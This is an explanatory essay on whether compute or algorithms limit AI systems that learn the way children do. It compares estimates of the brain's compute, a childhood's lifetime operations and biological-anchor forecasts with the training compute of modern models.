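# Hardware or algorithms: what limits AI systems that learn the way children develop

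## What developmental learning is, and what it means for hardware or algorithms to be the limit

Developmental learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a machine starts with little built in and develops its abilities from its own experience, roughly as a child does. Researchers have proposed such machines since the first years of electronic computing, but progress has been slow. AI forecasters disagree about why. Some think computers have been too weak. Others think nobody has found the right learning algorithm, and that faster computers would not make up for that.

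### From Turing's child machine to Cog

The proposal goes back to Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, and considered how long it would take to write a program for it by hand. He guessed that 10^9 binary digits of storage would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and that the program would therefore be short. He assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

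Turing did not expect to get the child program right the first time. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He thought it would be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. This kind of search over designs, in which each trial is a whole course of learning, is called an outer loop.

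Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming" rather than hardware. The parts of a 1950 computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he took this as a margin of safety. But this compares one component with one nerve cell, and a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at once. A thousandfold advantage in speed makes up for only a small part of that difference.

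Systematic work on child machines began only towards the end of the twentieth century, in the field of developmental robotics. One of its early projects was Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Brooks and Stein (1993), in *Building Brains for Bodies*, gave hardware as their reason for starting, since for the first time there was "plausibly enough computation available". Their first, low-budget computer had room for 256 processors at 16 MHz, or about 4 billion clock cycles a second in total. They meant to replace it with faster machines as they became available. Between September 1993 and September 1997, they planned to progress from eye movements through grasping and face recognition to "proto language". Joanna Bryson (1995), in *Joanna's Cog Page*, described the team's aim as something approaching human intelligence, at least that of a six-month-old.

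Five years into the project, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues reported in *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998) that Cog had learned to point at things it saw. It had first learned a map from what it saw to the eye movements that would bring a target into view, and reusing that map made it easier to learn to reach with its arm. The group's robots could also find a face and then the eyes in it, and copy a person's nod or shake of the head. These are cases of one skill helping the next, but they are far from the proto-language that the project had planned for 1997. Rodney Brooks, who had led the work, recounted in *Beyond Computation* (2002) that he left humanoid robotics in 2001 to study what separates living from non-living matter.

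Cog's shortfall does not show whether the hardware or the algorithms were the limit. The judgment at the time that there was enough computation may have been wrong, since a single AI chip today performs around 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, hundreds of thousands of times as many as Cog's first computer.

### The present-day version, and how it differs from a language model

Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, describe AIs that have bodies, start with innate competences and learn the rest by interacting with the world and with people. In one of their examples, a toddler sees his father standing at a closet door with his arms full of packages, leaves his building blocks and opens the door. Besides recognising the door, the child has to understand that his father has a goal, that the plan needs a free hand, and that the packages will fall if his father frees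 one. Stefik and Price report that developmental AIs have not yet surpassed pre-toddler children. They list nonverbal communication, speech, reading and writing as gaps, and a learner without these skills has no access to most of what other people know.

The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum makes a similar case. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, November 2025) reports a talk in which he traced the dream of a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child" to Turing. He mainly argued that human learning is cumulative, with people competent at simple things from the start and extending that competence to harder ones. An MIT group had entered a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for machines with an infant's common sense. Its system, which inferred an agent's probable goals from its actions, succeeded on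 98 percent of tasks modelled on infant development. That result is encouraging about the starting point but provides little evidence about growth from there. Tenenbaum said there was a long way to go, and asked for a faster cycle of experiments and benchmarks to drive the development of algorithms.

A language model learns differently from a child. Its developer gathers a large, fixed body of text and trains the model to predict missing pieces of it. After that, the model's internal settings usually stay fixed, so it can use what a person types during a conversation but learns nothing lasting from it. A child chooses what to look at, tries things out, sees at once what happens, and goes on learning for years. The child also needs much less material. Laura Schulz, a developmental psychologist at MIT, compared the difference in size between GPT-4's training data and a child's to the difference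 between the population of Tokyo and the number of people in the lecture room. If the room held about a hundred people, the ratio would be about 100,000 to one, though she meant the comparison as an illustration, not a measurement.

The phrase "trained once on a fixed corpus" fits current models less well than those of a few years ago. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from heise online, summarises an international expert panel's finding that improvements come increasingly from post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. Some post-training lets a model learn from the results of its own attempts, which is a step towards what a child does, but this learning normally ends before the model's public release.

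### The terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine performs each second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Estimates in this field are often so uncertain that only the power of ten matters. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

Training compute is all the operations that go into producing a trained system, and running compute is what the system uses afterwards. For a learner that never stops learning, such as a child, the same operations count as both. One can estimate the compute of a childhood by multiplying the brain's operations per second, a disputed number, by the seconds in a childhood.

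Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A child who learns a word after hearing it three times is more sample-efficient than a model that needs three hundred examples. Sample efficiency is separate from compute, since a learner that needs little experience can still use a lot of computation to process each piece of it.

In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In Turing's description, which is close to the modern one, whatever came just before a punishment becomes less likely to happen again, and whatever came just before a reward becomes more likely. He also saw that if the teacher has no other channel, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to work out the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit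 many times. Turing wanted the teacher to use other channels as well, such as a language for giving orders. A learner that has only rewards to go on needs a great many trials, and each trial takes compute or time.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a new algorithm gets the same result as last year's with a tenth of the operations, a training run of 10^25 FLOP using the new algorithm counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, with last year as the reference date. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists better network architectures, training methods and data among the sources of such gains on existing hardware.

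### Three questions in one

A binding constraint is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would raise what can be achieved. When people argue about whether hardware or algorithms are the binding constraint on developmental learners, they may have any of these questions in mind:

- (a) Would any known algorithm succeed if it had unlimited compute?
- (b) At today's margin, does more compute or a better algorithm buy more?
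- (c) How much compute does it take to find the better algorithm?

If compute were literally unlimited, one could simulate evolution, which is a known procedure, along with the worlds for creatures to evolve in, until something like a child appeared. The question about unlimited compute is therefore useful only if it assumes a cap, at some amount of compute that people might plausibly have.

In *The relationship between matter and life*, Brooks (2001) asked a similar question about why models of living systems never work as well as biology. He considered four explanations: a few wrong settings, models that were too simple, too little computing power, and a fundamental idea that nobody had yet imagined. He thought the first two unlikely. Chess was a good precedent for the third. A 1965 program already had the essential ideas and examined a few thousand moves a second. Deep Blue examined 200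 million a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov felt that it played as though it had a plan, although it had no planning stage. By contrast, Brooks wrote that even a computer with the processing power of a brain would not play Go well by brute-force search alone. He was right on this narrow point, since trained neural networks guided the search of DeepMind's AlphaGo when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

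Forecasters have argued most over the question about the margin. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out a "hardware argument" found in several earlier writers. On this argument, processing power beyond that of a human brain will become cheap within several decades, and someone will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Critics mostly attack the step from cheap hardware to software, since someone can own a powerful computer without knowing what to run on it. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog post on the same work, gives the critics some support. It notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

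That evidence predates the rise of large neural networks, and later progress is harder to interpret. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* attributes recent advances to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets, with computing power growing exponentially since 2012. When all three improve together, we can't tell from the record of progress alone which of them caused it.

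Which side is right affects what will happen when the first human-level system is built. If compute is the limit, that system will use nearly all the compute its builders can afford. If algorithms are the limit and hardware keeps improving, there will be far more hardware than one such system needs when somebody finds the algorithm, and the hardware's owners will be able to run many copies at once. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang.

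The compute needed to find an algorithm can change whether hardware or algorithms are the limit at the margin. Suppose that one full course of learning takes 10^23 FLOP and that researchers have to test a thousand designs before one works. The search then takes 10^26 FLOP. A laboratory with enough compute for any single trial might not have enough for the whole search. Its researchers would be right to say that they lack the algorithm, but they would need more compute to find it.

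Brooks's article unknowingly gives an example of this. He suggested that one wrong setting might be the number of layers of artificial neurons in a neural network, and that five might work better than the usual three. He doubted it, because somebody would surely have discovered this already. Networks today commonly have dozens of layers. Adding layers looks like a small design change, but researchers could see much of its value only once they had the computers and data to train deep networks. Sandberg, by contrast, suspected that the necessary inventions are rare and depend on insight, in which case more compute would not bring them much closer.

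### When compute and algorithms can stand in for each other

How much a learner gains from more compute or a better algorithm depends on how the two combine. Suppose an imaginary learner has 100 units of compute and an algorithm of quality 4, in arbitrary units. The level it reaches could be the product of the two numbers, or it could be the smaller of them, in which case increasing one input doesn't help without enough of the other.

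| | Level if the inputs multiply | Level if the smaller one decides |
|---|---|---|
| Today: compute 100, algorithm 4 | 400 | 4 |
| Ten times the compute: 1,000 and 4 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Algorithm ten times better: 100 and 40 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Algorithm a hundred times better: 100 and 400 | 40,000 | 100 |

If hardware and algorithms multiply each other's effects, a tenfold gain in either is worth the same, so it makes little sense to ask which is the limit without comparing their prices. If ten times the compute costs a billion dollars and a tenfold gain from better algorithms costs two hundred million in research, the laboratory should pay for the research.

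If the smaller input sets the level, cheaper compute does not help, because even ten times as much would leave the level at 4. Algorithms are the limit, but a hundredfold improvement in them would raise the level only 25-fold, from 4 to 100, where compute becomes the limit. One good discovery may therefore change the limit from algorithms to compute.

Chess was close to the multiplying case, since more speed made up for the lack of real strategy. Brute-force Go was close to the other case. Economists have a formula that covers both and everything in between. Effective compute assumes that hardware and algorithms multiply, so an old algorithm could match a new one if given enough extra hardware. If no known algorithm could produce a developmental learner on any computer that people could build, the improvement from a new algorithm that did so can't be measured in extra hardware.

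### Data and time as further limits

The missing input may also be experience, rather than compute or algorithms. Even with a good algorithm and a huge computer, a learner learns nothing without experience, which a robot has to collect with motors and cameras. It can collect some of this experience in simulation, but Brooks and colleagues pointed out that a simulator has to compute the gravity, friction and human company that a real robot gets from its surroundings.

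Learning in a real body takes time instead. A robot that learned at a child's pace would need two years to reach the level of a two-year-old, and testing ten designs one after another would take twenty years, however many computers were available. A laboratory could run a hundred robots at once and collect a hundred times the data, but this helps little when each new design depends on how the last one turned out. Sandberg made the same point about researchers, arguing that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand working on the same thing for ten.

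## The compute in one human childhood

The number of operations a child's brain performs between birth and adulthood is its speed multiplied by the length of childhood. If AI laboratories already use more operations than that to train a single model, weak hardware is a less likely explanation for the lack of AI systems that learn the way children develop. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, or 4.2 × 10^8 if only waking hours count, and the difference hardly matters here. The brain's speed in operations per second is much harder to estimate.

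### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections, at 100 instructions each, ten times a second, come to 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

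The last step, scaling the retina figure up to the whole brain, is the weak one. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that he had earlier scaled the same figure by the number of neurons and got 10^13 instructions a second, about a tenth of his 1998 figure. He also checked the 1998 figure against chess. Deep Blue did the work of a computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little support.

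Moravec correctly predicted that cheap machines would reach 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. He also held that AI improves at the pace of the hardware available to researchers. Robots with a child's general abilities have not arrived with that hardware, which is some evidence against this view. However, his figure covers only the compute needed to run a finished mind and leaves out the compute needed to train one.

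### Counting spikes

The most thorough estimate since then is by Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast the arrival of advanced AI. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He put most weight on counting the signals between neurons. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse, which travels to its synapses, the junctions where it affects other neurons. In a shorter account, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he multiplied three numbers:

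- The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
- A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach a synapse every second.
- Working out the effect of each of these takes between 1 and 100 FLOP. One FLOP is enough for the simplest models, and the rest is a margin for complications.

The product is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also included the compute needed to determine whether each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, about 10^11 neurons would need the same range. He thought this range would probably cover learning too, partly because some of the changes that store experience happen more slowly than spikes. He called the compute needed for learning a significant source of uncertainty, and learning is the part that matters most for a childhood.

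Carlsmith compared this result with three other kinds of estimate. One starts with the computing that artificial systems use to imitate part of the brain and scales it up to the whole, as Moravec did. Another uses Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, to calculate the most computing a 20-watt brain could do. A third is based on communication within the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections in the brain carry a signal each second. Computers in its sample performed roughly 600 FLOP for every connection they could follow in a standard test, so a brain with the same ratio would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

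| Method | Basis | Result for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes | Synapses × firing rate × FLOP per spike | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Retina, Moravec's figure | 10^9 a second, scaled up by 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second |
| Retina, recent neural networks | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, scaled up in the same way | 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Energy limit | 20 watts divided by the minimum energy per bit erased | At most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second |
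| Communication | Signals along connections, converted at the ratio found in computers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

The two retina rows differ by at least four orders of magnitude at the low end and five at the high end. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changing light. The neural networks capture more of these functions but may use far more operations than necessary. The scaling factor alone varies by three orders of magnitude, depending on whether it is based on volume, neurons, synapses or energy.

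Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have favored low figures.

### Byrnes's lower figure

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks Carlsmith was too cautious. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on the compute needed to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people have known the algorithm for about three years, long enough to make it efficient.

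Byrnes reaches his estimate by revising each of Carlsmith's three numbers. He prefers 10^14 synapses, because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from assuming that all neurons have as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He prefers a firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1. He also considers 1 FLOP per spike enough, citing a model in which the synapses and branches of a cortical neuron do little more than combine signals with AND and OR.

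Byrnes's last argument is that running an algorithm directly takes far less work than simulating a machine that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes thousands of times as much work. Counting operations per spike, he argues, is like counting the work of simulating the calculator. He would therefore cut the estimate by a factor of roughly 100, though he admits that he gives no justification for that number. With all these cuts the figure would fall to 10^12 or less, so 10^14 leaves him a margin. 10^14 is also roughly what one high-end gaming graphics card of 2023, the RTX 4090, can perform.

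Few forecasters went that low. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. He suspected that they were imagining scaled-up versions of today's algorithms. His own greatest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of work, and make up for it with scale. His low figure therefore depends on somebody finding a very good algorithm.

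### The lifetime totals

Multiplying the brain's compute per second by 6.3 × 10^8 seconds gives the compute of a twenty-year childhood. For comparison, published estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest training runs of 2025 at up to about 5 × 10^26.

| Brain's speed | Twenty years | Childhoods in GPT-4's training | Childhoods in a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
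|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP | about 320 | about 7,900 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | about 32 | about 790 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | about 0.3 | about 8 |

A two-year-old has used a tenth of these amounts. Two-year-olds are the more relevant comparison because the developmental AIs that Stefik and Price reviewed had not surpassed pre-toddler children. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the compute used to train GPT-4 would be enough for more than 300 children up to age two.

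A brain would have to run at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, thirty times Carlsmith's central figure, for a childhood to match the compute used to train GPT-4. To match the largest training runs of 2025, it would have to run at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above his preferred range.

### If neurons do more than the estimates assume

The totals would be far too low if a neuron's work were much more complicated than adding up its inputs. Carlsmith discusses a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues that used a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. If every neuron needed a network like that, the brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s and a childhood would take 6.3 × 10^29 FLOP, more than a thousand times the largest runs of 2025. Byrnes's pocket calculator example is a fair reply, since imitating everything a cell does takes more compute than doing only the part that matters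 for thinking, but it works only if someone can identify that part.

A brain emulation copies the internal workings of a brain, and the compute it needs depends on the level of detail it copies. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants at a workshop on emulation guessed that the necessary level of detail would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

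A developmental learner can use any method to learn what a child learns. It doesn't have to emulate a brain, so it doesn't require the compute at the upper end of this range. The upper end is closer to what it would take to build one without understanding how the brain learns. Developers who didn't know the learning algorithm would have to copy other details of the brain in case they mattered, which would take more hardware than running the algorithm alone.

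Nobody yet knows which biological details a brain simulation can leave out. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in the 1980s, but in 2020 Carlsmith could find no simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes later simulated worms that reproduce particular behaviours, but still treats the question of which details an emulation needs as open. More data alone may not settle it. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip in which they could observe and change everything. They found interesting patterns, but these did not explain how the chip processes information.

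### Memory and bandwidth

A computer also has to store what the learner knows and deliver it to the processors in time. In practice, memory and bandwidth, the rate at which data moves, are often insufficient, though Carlsmith assumed they would be enough. He mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain-sized network, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step.

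Byrnes argued that a mind needs very little memory. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might compress to 100 GB, and he guessed that it holds a hundred times as much of this knowledge as any person. That implies 1 GB for a tenth of the cortex and 10 GB for all of it. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would give about the same total.

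On this account, the brain stores about one bit for every thousand synapses. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses also compute, so a piece of knowledge used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. For example, hundreds of thousands of small patches in the parts of the cortex that first process vision probably each learn to detect edges, while an artificial network can learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere. If he is right, counting each synapse as one parameter (an adjustable number in a neural network) greatly overstates the size of the network that would do the same job.

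In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, perhaps 3 GB of compressed text. Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 GB, which is more than the 24 GB on a single RTX 4090 but would fit on five.

Byrnes also conceded that he had confused the information a brain ends up with and the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Similarly, engineers can get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes thinks a mind rarely uses this spare capacity once it has finished learning. But a child is learning all the time, so his memory figure is much less secure for a childhood than for an adult at work.

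Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physical limits of computing, counts synapses instead. In *Brain Efficiency*, he accepts that one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace. But with 10^14 synapses at one byte each, the network takes up 100 terabytes. One GPU has less than a thousandth of that memory, so the network needs about 1,000 GPUs.

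Cannell made two further objections in a comment on Byrnes's post. GPUs reach their advertised speed only when they multiply full grids of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a grid that contains them would be mostly zeros, and a GPU would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to do the brain's 10^14 useful operations per second. If the chip skipped the zeros, memory bandwidth would limit its speed, and running the network would take about 100 RTX 4090s just to supply enough bandwidth.

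Byrnes answers that a programmer would not lay out the network as the brain does. Cannell replies that a compressed representation has to use all its parameters for every question, while a large, sparse one looks up only the few it needs. They tried to settle this by comparing GPT-3 with the brain's language areas. Byrnes estimates that the brain uses about ten times as many operations as GPT-3 for a comparable piece of thinking, which suggests that its extra synapses do not save it any operations. Cannell estimates that the two use roughly the same number. Both had to guess what counts as a comparable piece of thinking, so the comparison provides little evidence.

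Emulation researchers Zanichelli and colleagues lean towards Cannell's view, naming memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, ahead of raw processing power. But their simulations follow the brain's own wiring, which Byrnes expects a good programmer to avoid. Even if Cannell is right, a thousand GPUs are a small cluster for a leading AI company, though far more than most university groups can use for one experiment. Memory therefore affects who can work on brain-sized learners more than it affects whether the work can be done at all.

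### Twenty years in sequence

A total in FLOP does not show how long the work takes. GPT-4's training may have used as many operations as thirty childhoods, but a developer can process a huge number of passages of text at the same time because the text already exists. A child's experiences come in order, because what she can learn at four depends on what she learned at three, and what she sees next depends on what she does now.

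Memory bandwidth partly limits how fast a single childhood can run. Suppose Cannell's thousand GPUs each read 10^12 bytes a second, as chips of around 2022 did. Together they can read all 100 terabytes ten times a second. In Cannell's version with the zeros included, the brain updates about a hundred times a second, so this cluster would run at a tenth of human speed at best, and a twenty-year childhood would take two centuries. If the cluster could read only the synapses that a spike had just reached, human speed would require 10^13 to 10^14 bytes a second. The cluster could then run ten to a hundred times faster than that, and the childhood would take between ten weeks and two years. This is a best case, because real chips are slow at such scattered reading. A faster childhood needs more chips or a sparser algorithm, even when the chips can easily perform the total number of operations.

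Cannell points out that once the thousand GPUs hold the network, they can run about a thousand copies of it at once, because each time a chip fetches a stored connection strength, it can use it for every copy. The copies would have separate experiences and pool what they learned. Each copy would then need only about one GPU's worth of hardware, and the group would collect a thousand years of experience every year. But the copies must share one set of connection strengths, so they can't grow into different individuals. No copy gets a longer history to build on either, and a thousand one-year-olds may not know what one ten-year-old knows. A system that learned faster than a child would also need surroundings that responded faster, which a simulator might provide but parents and teachers could not.

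### Why training costs so much more than running

Byrnes points out an odd difference between people and language models in the ratio of the compute used for learning to the compute used in a year of work. Raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of twenty takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work, because the brain runs at much the same rate for all twenty years. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, suggested that the same ratio for a human-level AI might be "several hundred million". Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated this figure from language models.

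Suppose a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and one copy of it then writes ten tokens a second for a year, or about 3 × 10^8 tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as producing one, because training also requires calculating how to adjust the parameters. Training the model therefore takes about 100,000 times as much compute as running one copy for a year. This ratio rises if larger models need more data, as larger language models have tended to.

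The hardware needed for training depends heavily on which ratio applies. In either case, the trained system runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, which comes to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP over a year. With a ratio of 20, training takes 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a small fraction of what GPT-4's training took. With a ratio of 300 million, it takes about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times as much as the largest training runs of 2025.

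One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman among others, is that the brain is undertrained for its size. By the rules that developers use to match a language model's size to its data, a network as large as the brain should learn for millions of years, but no animal lives that long. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is the main reason, because people's skills level off sooner than it would suggest and he thinks the cortex learns differently from a language model.

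Cannell's explanation is that brains and AI developers face different constraints. A brain can add synapses more easily than years of learning, so evolution produced a very large network that learns a lot from each experience. An AI developer has plenty of text but little fast memory, and therefore trains a smaller network for much longer. Moravec had noted a further reason in 1998: each animal has to learn for itself, but what one robot learns can be copied to others. A company can pay to train one robot and sell many copies of what it learned, so a ratio that would be disastrous for an animal can be profitable for the company.

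### Whether the totals clear hardware of blame

Frontier training runs probably already use more compute than a human childhood, but this does not by itself rule out hardware as the limit. GPT-4's training run used less than a childhood only if the brain performs more than about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. For the largest runs of 2025, the threshold is 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's figures make brain speeds above either threshold possible but unlikely.

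The conclusion also assumes a learner that gets as much out of its experience as a child does, and no one knows how to build one. The childhood total is the compute needed to train such a learner. A laboratory that had the algorithm for it would probably not be limited by hardware. A laboratory with only today's algorithms might need closer to 10^30 FLOP for the same result, if it could reach it at all, and would be right to feel short of compute. People who think algorithms are the limit and people who think hardware is can therefore both accept the figures in this section. They disagree about whether the better algorithm is within reach. Byrnes, who published an essay in 2025 on how a new kind of AI might appear suddenly, expects that a small team could work out what matters in the brain's design.

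Cannell uses similar numbers but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In his model, the capability of any efficient learner, biological or artificial, is proportional to its training compute, P = C × T, where C is operations per cycle and T is the number of cycles. He puts a honey bee at 10^17 operations over its life, a raven at 2 × 10^22, GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 and a human at 10^25, and on that basis he expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032. He accepts that this may take new algorithms, but he thinks ideas are easy to come up with and take a lot of compute to test, so the algorithms will follow once enough compute is available.

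The model gets the broad order right. But its list spans fourteen orders of magnitude, from a roundworm at 10^11 to a human at 10^25, so the ranking would look much the same even if a better algorithm were worth a factor of a hundred. The model also predicts only a general level of ability, not which abilities a system will have. By Cannell's figures, training GPT-4 took two human lifetimes' worth of compute, and training the largest models of 2025 took fifty. These systems write and program better than most people, but unlike a child they normally stop learning when their training ends, which total compute does not explain.

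The totals also leave out the compute needed to find the learning algorithm. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousand trials of a full childhood each would take 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the largest training run of 2025. The count also starts at birth, when the child already has a brain whose layout and learning rules evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the lifetime total to forecast the cost of training advanced AI, but only as one of several possible starting points.

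## What evolution supplied, and the cost of finding it again

Evolution's outer loop produced the design of a newborn's brain, including its layout and its preference for some experiences over others. Each animal's life tested one design, and the designs that left the most offspring became the starting point for the next round of changes.

The compute needed for an outer loop is the compute for one trial multiplied by the number of trials. For a learner like a child, one trial may be a whole childhood. Researchers who could write down a working design straight away would need only one trial, while repeating evolution's whole search would take about 10^18 times the compute of one childhood, on the estimates below. The compute needed for the search is therefore far more uncertain than the speed of the brain.

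Evolution's outer loop is also slow. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. He calculates that if even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He thinks evolution is a bad guide to AI training because developers do not train AI systems through this kind of outer loop. But the designers of a developmental learner still have to choose its learning rules and rewards, so they need at least a small outer loop.

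### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known estimates of these compute requirements come from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which the report describes as AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. Cotra asked how much compute training such a system would take with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody knew, she took several quantities from biology as possible answers, called them anchors, and gave each a probability.

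The lifetime anchor assumes that AI learns about as efficiently as a person. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by an inefficiency factor centred on 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary.

The genome anchor treats the search for a learner as a training problem in its own right. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and Cotra assumed that researchers would have to find about that many adjustable numbers. The computation needed then depends on what she called the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change made a system better or worse. For a change to a learner's design, collecting that data might take years of the learner's life. Cotra used an average of about five years, with the learner running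 at 10^16 FLOP/s. Her median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP corresponds to roughly two billion five-year trials.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. Cotra also had three anchors based on neural networks that perform about ten times as many operations per second as the brain. These anchors differ only in horizon length.

| Anchor | Median training compute | Cotra's probability |
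|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^28 after she ruled out the lowest values | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

She gave the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that even evolution's compute would be too little.

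Cotra doubted that researchers could soon search over something as compact as a genome. In an ordinary neural network, each parameter takes part in between 1 and 100 operations per step, whereas in a genome-like design each would have to control millions of them. Researchers would need either to understand how genes build a brain or to invent an equally good alternative. She also argued that if the genome anchor were right, about $2.25 million would pay for a model that learned new video games as well as a person does. No such model existed in 2020, despite several attempts, which she considered substantial evidence against the anchor.

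### The factor of 1,000

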